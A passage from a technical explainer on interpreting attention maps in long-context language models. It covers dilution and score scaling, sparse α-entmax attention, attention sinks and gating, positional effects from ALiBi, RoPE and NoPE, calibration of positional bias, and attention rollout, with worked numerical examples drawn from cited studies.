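The calculated attention is a rough estimate because the measured leads are averages over whole passages, whereas softmax responds mostly to the few highest scores in each. The gap between the two leads also narrowed from 8.0 points to 4.1 as the share of hard distractors grew. The match doesn't show that lost attention caused the errors, since a misleading passage can cause an error even when the model also attends to the right one. But accuracy barely moved while the calculated attention fell from 0.83 to 0.49,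 and the model still answered 62 percent of questions with about a hundredth of the attention on the gold document. It had probably learned some of those answers in training.

Input length itself affected accuracy. Gao and colleagues started with about 131,000 tokens and removed either mostly hard or mostly random passages. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way as they cut the input to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard passages helped more only when almost none of them were left.

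### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required lead grows with ln *n*, the obvious remedy is to multiply every score by a factor that grows at the same rate, as *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed. In its translation experiment, scaling helped when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones, but it made no significant difference when training and test lengths matched.

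Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax multiplies each score $s_j$ by *c* ln *n*, where *c* is a number that each head learns. Because $e^{c \ln n}$ is the same as $n^c$, this amounts to replacing *e* with a base that grows with the input:

$$a_j = \frac{n^{c s_j}}{\sum_m n^{c s_m}}$$

For one token that leads all the others by Δ, the weight becomes approximately

$$a \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - c\Delta}}$$

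When Δ is above 1/*c*, the exponent is negative and the weight approaches 1 as the input grows, but when Δ is below 1/*c*, the weight still falls towards zero. Nakanishi sets *c* to 0.168 when adding the method to a model already trained on 1,024-token texts, which puts the threshold at about 6. A token with a lead of 10 would then get 0.99 of the attention at a thousand tokens and 0.9999 at a million. A token with a lead of 5 would get 0.25 at a thousand tokens and 0.10 at a million.

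Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on 1,024-token sequences, then hid a seven-digit number in 8,000 tokens of text. In the standard model, even the head that attended most to the number gave it almost no weight, and the model failed to retrieve it. The Scalable-Softmax model attended strongly to the number and usually retrieved it. Switching an already trained model to Scalable-Softmax helped only partly. Nakanishi also changed a setting in how the models encode position, without retraining them, and this hurt the standard model even on short texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution.

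Gao and colleagues tried a cruder version on Llama-3.1-8B, dividing all scores by 0.9 without retraining. This increases every lead by 11 percent, which should increase the attention on the gold document, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the model's other weights had adapted to the original scale.

It isn't settled that ln *n* is the right factor, either. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive it for a simplified model in which all tokens are equally similar to one another. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, drop that assumption and count *N*(*t*), the number of tokens whose scores are within *t* of the highest. The critical factor is then

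$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

Multiplying the scores by much less than Λ leaves the top tokens with almost equal weights, while multiplying by much more gives a single token nearly all the weight. When all competitors trail by the same Δ, Λ is ln(*n*)/Δ, the logarithmic rule again. Other patterns of scores give other rules. Hayase and Karakida tried factors proportional to (ln *n*) raised to various powers. Qwen-7B-Chat, on inputs longer than the 8,192 tokens it was trained for, predicted text best with a power between 2 and 2.5. A small GPT model that learned its own factors, at lengths of up to 1,024 tokens, ended up with a power of 0.4 or 0.5.

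*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the keys as random directions in space and finds a different critical factor, one that grows as a power of *n*. A few tokens share most of the attention only near that factor. So the sharpness of an attention map depends partly on a scaling rule that the model's designers chose, and a sharp map isn't evidence that the model had a clear reason to give one passage more weight.

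### Attention with exact zeros

A more radical remedy is to replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens no weight at all. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use α-entmax:

$$a_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero, and τ is a threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. With α = 2, each weight is the amount by which its score exceeds τ.

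In the earlier example, the tokens in "Yesterday Ravi lost his" had scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1. With α = 2 the threshold is 2, so "Ravi" gets a weight of 1 and the other three tokens get exactly zero. If the score of "Yesterday" rose to 2.5, the threshold would be 2.25, and "Ravi" would get 0.75 and "Yesterday" 0.25. Adding a million tokens with scores below 2.25 would change neither weight, whereas under softmax each added token would get a small share of the attention.

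Dilution can still happen if the number of tokens above the threshold grows as fast as the input. The function may also cut off too much, because the range of scores widens with length while the threshold stays close to the highest score. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore add a learned scaling that can increase or decrease with ln *n*. Their model, trained on 64 tokens, reached 95.3 percent accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a synthetic recall task. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger language models, using α-entmax to select blocks of text and ordinary softmax to divide attention among the tokens inside them. Its accuracy was comparable to that of full attention with 75 percent of the input left out.

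In an attention map from such a model, a zero means only that this head received nothing directly from that token. The token's content may still have reached the head through a neighboring token.

### Size and rank

Dilution reduces the size of a weight without affecting its rank. Dividing one softmax weight by another cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}$$

If the scores stay the same, adding a million tokens leaves this ratio unchanged. In the opening example, the leading token's weight of 0.02 would be almost invisible on a heat map with a color scale from 0 to 1. If the scale ran from 0 to the largest weight in the row, the same token would be the only bright spot. But in a row where nothing stands out, that scale would also brighten a token with a weight of two millionths, just because it has the largest weight. A reader needs both the token's rank and its weight,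 preferably with the weight compared to an even share of 1/*n*.

A small weight doesn't necessarily mean a small effect on the head's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that when a token has a weight of 0.02, the other 98 percent of the output could, in the worst case, all point towards a wrong answer. The typical case may be much milder. If the other million value vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel out, and their average would be about a thousandth as long as any one of them. The relevant token's contribution would then be about 20 times as long as everything else combined. Real value vectors share some directions, so they cancel less.

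Ranks become less informative further down the list, where tiny differences in score decide the order. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* compared attention maps by rank, keeping the order of only the top 10,000 positions and treating the rest as tied.

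## Why does so much attention fall on tokens without content?

In most trained models, a large part of a head's attention lands on a single token, usually the first, even though dilution spreads attention over more tokens as the input grows. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it is often only a marker for the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in 78 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the beginning marker received more than 0.8 of the attention on average. A heat map of such a head shows one bright column at the left edge, whatever the document is about.

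The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is useful. It does the least harm on a token with a very short value vector. Suppose a marker token's value vector has length 0.1 and every word's has length 10. A head with 0.99 of its attention on the marker has an output no longer than 0.2, while a head that attends fully to one word has an output of length 10.

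Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the beginning-of-sequence marker otherwise. Among the tokens they plotted, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run models on endless text without running out of memory. The obvious method is to store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

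| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed tokens at the start of its input, but it hardly mattered which ones. In many heads, these tokens, called the attention sink, supply most of the softmax denominator. If the sink holds 0.99 of a head's attention, deleting it makes every other weight a hundred times larger.

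### Why models learn them

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama-style models and saw sinks appear after one to two thousand training steps. Sinks don't depend on meaningful text. The paper counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 99 percent of heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on natural text and 91 percent on random tokens. The first token's key aligns with almost every query, while its value vector is short. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that computes each token's weight separately, with no fixed total, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

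*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention can't do some tasks without attention sinks. In the task used for the proof, the input is a beginning marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. It must output zero everywhere else.

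The proof for a one-layer model works by contradiction. If the head puts a fixed share of its attention on content tokens away from the trigger, it can output zero only by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, which also removes the content it must output at the trigger. So the attention has to go to the marker, and the marker's share approaches 1 as the permitted error approaches zero. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a strong sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model without the sum-to-one rule that solves the task with no attention on the marker.

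The task resembles what the apostrophe head does, but it is synthetic, and the experiments used 16 tokens. The proof doesn't show how many heads in a language model perform this kind of task.

Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose. Every layer of attention blends the vectors of different tokens, and with enough layers and enough text the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Idle heads slow this blending. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. This evidence is suggestive, but a model that always saw the marker in training may behave oddly without it for other reasons. They also trained models with 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but many when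 the texts were longer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the short contexts in training matter more. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and varied which positions counted towards the training loss. A model graded only from position 1,024 onwards never has to predict a word from a short context.

| Positions graded in training | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
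|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting some heads ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough. The first three rows and the finding that longer training texts produce more sinks could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The effect of length was largest among the shorter texts and then levelled off, and it was measured in much smaller models with much less training.

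The model in the last row had about an eighth of the usual sinks but predicted text as well as any other in the table, which is harder to fit with the idea that capable models need many sinks. This doesn't conflict with the proof, which requires a sink only where a softmax head has to switch off. A chat model has to answer short prompts as well as long ones, so it would probably keep its sinks even with a million-token window.

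The mechanism that produces sinks also differs between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2, where the first token received 0.563 of the attention in layers 4 to 11. Erasing the token's identity barely changed that share, to 0.561, but giving the token the position signal of the second token cut the share to 0.017. The sink also depended on a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and many models with strong sinks have no such constant. A tool that recognizes sinks by their internal signature in one model may therefore miss them in another.

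### A gate in place of a sink

If sinks exist because heads can't switch off, an explicit off switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. For each head, the model computes a gate from the current token's vector $x_i$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. When the gate's values are near zero, the head's output is also near zero, whichever tokens it attends to. In models with 15 billion parameters, the average attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and in one layer it fell from 83 to 4 percent.

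Their weaker versions of the gate are the best evidence for why this works:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each number in each head's output | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors before they are added up | 29.7% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% |
| Unable to close below one half | 45.1% |

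The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can close almost completely, depending on the current token. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their 7-billion-parameter models, gates that responded to the current token's vector cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 to 4.5 percent. Fixed gates cut it only to 42.2 percent.

However, removing the sink doesn't make the attention map more faithful. The average gate value in the best version was 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed. A gated head can put all its attention on ordinary words and pass on almost nothing, and its map would look like that of a head that was using those words. In a model with sinks, the bright first column at least shows that the head is idle. A map of a gated model has to include the gate values to show this.

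### The lengths tested so far

Most of these measurements come from short texts. Ran-Milo and colleagues used 40 tokens, Gu and colleagues recommend 64 for comparing models, and the gated models were trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, September 2026) compared the lengths used in earlier work and reported that nobody had yet taken these measurements at a million tokens.

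Their comparison lists two long inputs. The first is a stream of 4 million tokens that Xiao and colleagues processed, but their model stored at most a few thousand tokens at a time, so no head attended over the whole stream. The second comes from the gating paper's 128,000-token results, which are scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. The gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Those scores show that gating helped after the context was extended, but they don't measure how much attention the first token received.

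Rizwan and colleagues plan to measure attention sinks at up to a million tokens in Kimi K3, an open model in which only 24 of 93 layers have attention weights to measure. So far they have tested only models with about a million parameters, on inputs of up to 768 tokens. Three training runs of the same design put 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent of attention on the first token, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

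In these models, the first token's average share fell from 31.6 percent at 96 tokens to 12.6 percent at 768. Compared with an even split, it rose from 30 to 97 times, which Rizwan and colleagues interpret as the sink getting worse. But that ratio rises with length even if the scores stay exactly the same. For a sink that leads every other token by Δ, the formula for a single leading token gives

$$n \cdot a = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

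which climbs towards $e^{\Delta}$ as *n* grows. The rising ratio therefore doesn't show a stronger preference for the first token.

The same formula suggests that sinks could weaken in very long inputs. A sink that holds 0.99 of a head's attention among a thousand tokens scores about 11.5 points higher than each of the others. With the same lead, it would hold only 0.09 among a million tokens, and keeping 0.99 would require a lead of 18.4. If the lead doesn't grow, heads that are idle on a short text would spread most of their attention across a long document. Their attention maps would then show small weights on text they don't use.

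### Reading a bright sink

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but contributes little. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a heavily weighted token is a sink.

Models that attend only backward compute the first token's vector from that token alone, so the vector is the same whatever text follows. A large weight on the first token therefore can't mean that the head is drawing on the document. It usually means that the head is inactive on that input, though it may be active on another. Ran-Milo reproduces a published example from Llama 2 7B, a head that attends to many different tokens in computer code but attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text.

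Sinks further into the text are harder to interpret. Periods and line breaks can become sinks too, and their vectors may have gathered information from the words before them. Rizwan and colleagues describe two views in the literature, one that heads attend to sinks when they are idle and another that models use sinks to store information for later. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of the tokens that typically become sinks were nearly identical after normalization, the rescaling step before each layer's attention. This leaves little room for stored information, at least in those tokens. But a long report has tens of thousands of periods, and not all of them are sinks, so attention on a period could mean either that a head is idle or that it is using information from the sentence.

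### Dropping the sink and rescaling

A simple way to make the rest of the map visible is to delete the sink and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one again:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}}$$

This keeps the ranking of the other tokens within a head but erases the difference between an idle head and a busy one. In the example below, the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 10.

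| | Idle head | Busy head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Weight on token A | 0.008 | 0.72 |
| Weight on all other tokens | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Weight on A after dropping the sink and rescaling | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Original weight on A × length of its value vector | 0.08 | 7.2 |

After rescaling, both heads seem to rely on token A equally, although A contributes 90 times as much to the output of the busy head.

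Averaging over heads makes this worse. Suppose a layer has two busy heads that attend to A, as in the table, and eight idle heads whose small remaining weight goes mostly to a comma, which gets 0.008 from each. In the average of the original weights, A gets 0.144 and the comma 0.0064. After rescaling, A gets 0.16 and the comma 0.64, so the comma now has the largest weight on the map. This could easily happen in the largest Llama model, where most heads are usually idle. Rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers, would carry the error into its result.

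Hiding the sink without rescaling the remaining weights is safer because they still show how little attention an idle head gave to the text.

### Weighting by the value vectors

The last row of the table uses a method from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each weight by the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix $W_O$ has transformed it:

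$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

In a test on 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's heads put large attention weights on a separator token that marks where one piece of text ends. Earlier researchers had suspected that this was a way of doing nothing. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's transformed vector supports them, because the separator's contribution turned out to be small. The higher the separator's weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths typically stayed within 22 percent of a head's average, so the multiplication greatly reduces the apparent importance of tokens like the separator but changes that of most other tokens only a little.

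Value weighting distinguishes idle heads from busy ones, but it ignores the direction of the vectors. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each have length 3 but cancel in the output. In long inputs, many small contributions that align are a bigger problem. Ten thousand tokens that each contribute 0.001 in the same direction add up to 10, more than token A contributes in the busy head, yet each would be too small to see on the map.

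A long contribution may also point in a direction that later layers don't use, and so have no effect on the answer. The method doesn't correct for mixing either, since it still credits the position that a head read from.

The method also leaves out how tokens compete for attention. In the idle head above, the sink contributes only 0.099 to the output, but deleting it from the input would raise token A's contribution from 0.08 to 8 if the scores stayed the same. By ablation, the sink is one of the most influential tokens in the input, as the perplexity of 5,158 shows. It has this influence because it reduces the other tokens' weights, an effect that a map of contributions can't show. An ordinary passage can also affect an answer by drawing attention away from a better passage. For the first few tokens, replacement is a fairer test than deletion, because putting line breaks in their place removes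 the words but preserves the sink.

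## How does a token's position change the attention it gets?

The basic attention formula matches a query with a key without using the distance between them, so a token 100,000 places back would get the same score as an identical one 10 places back. Word order matters in language, so most designs adjust the scores for position, which affects every attention map they produce.

### A penalty for distance

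In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) introduced one of the simplest adjustments, called ALiBi. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own fixed slope *m*. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Layers with more heads space the slopes more closely, but the gentlest one in the standard recipe is still 1/256. Even at that slope, the weight of distant text falls quickly:

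| Tokens back | Points subtracted | Weight relative to an equally good match at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 39 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100,000 | 391 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ |

Veličković and colleagues found that the scores in any one head of Gemma 7B spread over at most 32.74 points. A lead that large would make up for only about 8,400 tokens of distance, so a token 100,000 places back gets effectively zero weight, however well its key matches the query. It could still influence the output indirectly, through the tokens in between.

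The penalty also limits dilution. If every key matches the query equally well, the head with the gentlest slope gives 98 percent of its attention to the most recent 1,000 tokens, whether the input has ten thousand tokens or a million. The penalty alone therefore makes this head's attention map bright at the end and dark everywhere else.

### Rotation

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) is more common today and harder to summarize. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before computing the dot product, the head turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position 130 meets a key at position 100, the query's arrow has turned 30 steps further than the key's, so only the distance between the tokens matters. At a distance of *m* tokens, the score is

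$$s(m) = \sum_n A_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

Here $A_n$ depends on the lengths of the two arrows in pair *n*, $\varphi_n$ is the angle between them before any turning, and $\omega_n$ is how fast the pair turns.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, with Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes over 5,215 full turns across 32,768 tokens and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. Over a million tokens with the same settings, the fastest would make about 159,000 turns and the slowest about 0.4 of a turn.

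People often say that RoPE makes attention decay with distance. A single pair doesn't behave that way. Suppose a pair makes one full turn every 1,000 tokens and can add at most 4 points to the score:

| Distance | Key A, aligned with the query at distance 0 | Key B, opposed to it at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | −4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 4 | −4 |

The argument for decay is about the sum over many pairs, which tends to shrink with distance if all the arrows are aligned at distance zero, because they then get out of step. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives a roughly logarithmic decline by assuming that the query and key match about equally well at every speed. With Llama 3's settings, a little under half of the score would remain at 1,000 tokens and between a quarter and a third at 10,000, which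 is a far gentler decline than ALiBi's.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed that whether attention scores decline with distance depends on the queries and keys. Scores declined when every number in the queries and keys was the same, but when they drew the numbers at random from a bell curve, the expected score was zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets its highest weight at that distance.

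Barbero and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 7B that attend by position, apparently whatever the text is about. One, in the first layer, attends to the previous token, and the other, in the last layer, attends to the current token. Their attention maps are sharp but don't show which passage mattered.

Trained models give more attention to nearby text, even though RoPE doesn't make this inevitable. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) averaged the attention weights in Qwen2.5-7B and in a version of Llama 3 8B with a million-token window, and found markedly higher weights on the current token and its closest neighbors.

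RoPE can also change which of two tokens ranks higher, which dilution alone can't do. In the table above, key A leads key B by 8 points at distance 0 and trails it by 8 at distance 500. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. When they adjusted the strength of the fast-turning pairs without retraining, accuracy rose by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This suggests that position effects change the models' answers as well as their attention maps.

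### Layers with no positional encoding

Some recent models leave positional encoding out of the layers that attend to the whole input. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 has no positional encoding at all, because the gradual forgetting in its other layers already conveys token order.

Position affects attention scores even in layers without positional encoding, according to Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. They trained models with 120 and 350 million parameters that alternate between local and global layers. In local layers, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the latest 64. Global layers attend to everything and have no positional encoding. If a local layer spreads its attention evenly, two neighboring tokens average over windows that share 63 of 64 tokens, so they get similar vectors.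 Tokens 40 places apart share 24, and tokens 64 apart share none. A global head that matches similar vectors will therefore favor nearby tokens.

Dawes and colleagues found this preference in the global layers' scores. It was weak before training began and grew soon after. Models with the kind of linear layer that Kimi K3 uses showed it too. The researchers measured distances of up to 4,096 tokens, so how far the preference reaches in a million-token input is unknown. But position still affects an attention map from a layer without positional encoding.

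### More attention at both ends

Over a whole prompt, these effects often produce a U-shaped pattern of attention. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a 16,000-token window, questions with 20 documents each. They averaged the attention weights over each document's tokens and over all heads and layers. Documents at the start and end got more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. Attention sinks may explain part of the peak at the start. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that position effects also build up across layers, enough to produce a U shape before any training.

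In *Attention Basin* (2025; ACL conference, 2026), Yi, Zeng and colleagues found the same U shape in ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. When they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" from a test with 20 documents, the U shape disappeared. They conclude that models favor the first and last items in a set when they can see where each item begins. That may be right, but punctuation itself often attracts attention, so removing it could have flattened the curve for that reason instead.

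An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) trained a model to learn its own attention adjustment for each distance. The first layers learned a steady penalty much like ALiBi's, while layers 10 to 24 learned almost no penalty for distant tokens.

The U shape in attention is different from "lost in the middle", which is a pattern in accuracy. In the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, Vicuna answered 72 percent of questions correctly when the gold document came first, 47 percent when it came tenth and 51 percent when it came last. The two patterns may be connected, but measuring one does not measure the other. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the dip in accuracy is strongest when the input fills no more than half of the context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start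 fades, and models do better the closer the information is to the end. Rizwan and colleagues found that attention on the first token and uneven recall across positions changed independently in their very small models.

### Subtracting a baseline

If position adds attention to a document whatever its content, a researcher can try to measure that amount and remove it. This is called calibration. Hsieh and colleagues start from a simple model of the attention that a document gets at position *k*:

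$$\text{attention}(\text{doc}, k) = \text{relevance}(\text{doc}) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

They put a meaningless dummy document at position *k* and record its attention. Its relevance is the same everywhere, so any differences between positions come from the bias. They then subtract the dummy's attention from the real document's. Another option is to divide by it. In this invented example, the choice matters:

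| | Document A (first) | Document B | Document C | Document D (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured attention | **12.0** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Dummy at the same position | 11.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | **3.0** |
| Ratio | 1.04 | **2.25** | 1.25 | 1.38 |

The raw weights favor A, subtraction favors D and division favors B. For a single ALiBi head, division is the right choice, because a penalty on the score multiplies the weight:

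$$a_{ij} \propto e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} \times e^{-m(i-j)}$$

No such rule holds for an average over many heads, or for RoPE, where the effect of distance depends on the query and key. A baseline measured on a dummy document may not fit another document.

Hsieh and colleagues checked their model on 100 questions. When one document got more attention than another at one position, it also got more at another position in 72 percent of comparisons, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The subtraction model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the measurements, and those of a version corresponding to division had 0.75, so the data don't favor either.

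Even this rough correction made a large difference. With the gold document in the middle, they counted how often it was among the three documents with the most attention:

| Number of documents | Raw attention | Calibrated attention | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 74% | 30% |
| 20 | 21% | 68% | 15% |

Raw attention was barely better than chance. The weights did contain information about relevance, but position was hiding it.

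The method needs an extra run of the model for each document position. A million-token input made up of 1,000-token documents would take a thousand extra runs, as many as ablation.

Yi and colleagues estimate a baseline once per model by averaging the first layer's attention to placeholder documents over about 400 prompts. They use it to put the most relevant document in the position that gets the most attention. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, average accuracy with five documents per question was 44.7 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for random order and 43.6 percent for putting the most relevant document last. On a second dataset, the advantage over putting the most relevant document last was only 0.2 points. The experiment also provides little evidence about attention maps, because it changes the input instead of correcting the weights.

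A third approach takes the baseline from the prompt itself. In *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), a paper produced by an automated research system, Tang, Hu and colleagues assume that nearly all documents are irrelevant. They leave out the few with the most attention and use the typical weight of the rest in each stretch of positions as the baseline. Then they sort the documents by corrected attention, with the highest last, and ask the question again.

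With about 166 documents and 28,000 tokens, one Llama 2 model scored 94.8 percent with or without the correction. For another, which strongly favored recent text, the correction raised accuracy from 47.2 to 55.8 percent. Tang and colleagues chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results, so the real gain may be smaller. This baseline needs no extra runs, which makes it the most practical of the three for very long inputs. But if a whole chapter is relevant, the baseline will include some of that relevance, and the corrected map will understate the chapter's importance.

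### When position is part of the explanation

Calibration treats the effect of position on attention as an error and subtracts it. If a model actually relies more on recent text, this subtraction makes the attention map less faithful to what the model used.

Some evidence suggests that a token's position affects its influence on the output as well as the attention it gets. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) estimated influence without attention weights and still found that models favor the beginning and end of short texts. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) argues that models develop such preferences because some training tasks reward recalling early information and others reward recalling recent information. Hsieh and colleagues examined 712 wrong answers that Vicuna gave when the gold document was in the middle. In 74 percent of them, the document with wording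 most similar to the answer was in the half that got more attention.

They also changed the model's own attention to match the calibrated values. This raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points across two models and two datasets when the gold document was in the middle. But when the gold document was the first of 20, Vicuna's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 71.9 to 66.4 percent. The preference for the first document had been helping there, and they acknowledge that it may be useful in some tasks.

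The ranking results have a similar problem. Calibrated attention ranked the gold document in the top three for 68 percent of questions, but the unmodified model answered only 47 percent correctly. If both figures come from the same questions, then for at least 21 percent of them, the gold document ranked in the top three but the model answered incorrectly. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the gold document had no influence, but a reader could easily conclude from the calibrated attention that the model had relied on it when the model had copied from the first document.

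So calibration is useful for finding a relevant document the model may have neglected, but riskier for explaining an answer the model has already given. Ablation could show whether measured or calibrated attention is closer to the actual influence, but none of these three calibration papers includes that comparison. Until someone makes it, it is safer to show the measured attention and the baseline side by side. In the invented example, document A would have 12.0 beside a baseline of 11.5, so a reader could see that it got the most attention and that a meaningless document in its place would have got nearly as much.

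## Can rollout trace influence through all the layers?

The corrections so far deal with sinks and position, but not with the mixing of information between tokens. Rollout is the best-known attempt to follow attention back through the layers to the original tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it as a better guide to the influence of those tokens than the raw weights of any one layer.

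Rollout first averages the attention maps of all the heads in a layer, which gives one map $W_l$ per layer. It then mixes that map half and half with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token gives all its weight to itself:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

The identity stands for the residual path, which carries each token's vector past the heads unchanged. Finally, rollout multiplies the layers:

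$$\text{rollout} = A_L\,A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each row of the result is an estimate of how much every input token contributed to the final vector at one position.

Take a model with two layers and the three tokens "Ravi lost his". "Ravi" comes first, so it can attend only to itself. The other rows might look like this, with the mixed values in brackets:

| | Ravi | lost | his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention from "lost" | 0.8 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.6) | – |
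| Layer 1, attention from "his" | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.7) |
| Layer 2, attention from "his" | 0.1 (0.05) | 0.8 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.55) |

"Ravi" can reach the final vector at "his" by three paths. The direct path in layer 2 contributes 0.05. The path through "lost" contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the path through "his" contributes 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. The total is 0.32, compared with 0.295 for "lost" and 0.385 for "his". On the layer 2 map, "lost" has eight times the weight of "Ravi", but rollout puts "Ravi" slightly ahead of "lost" because the vector at "lost" already included a lot from "Ravi" after layer 1.

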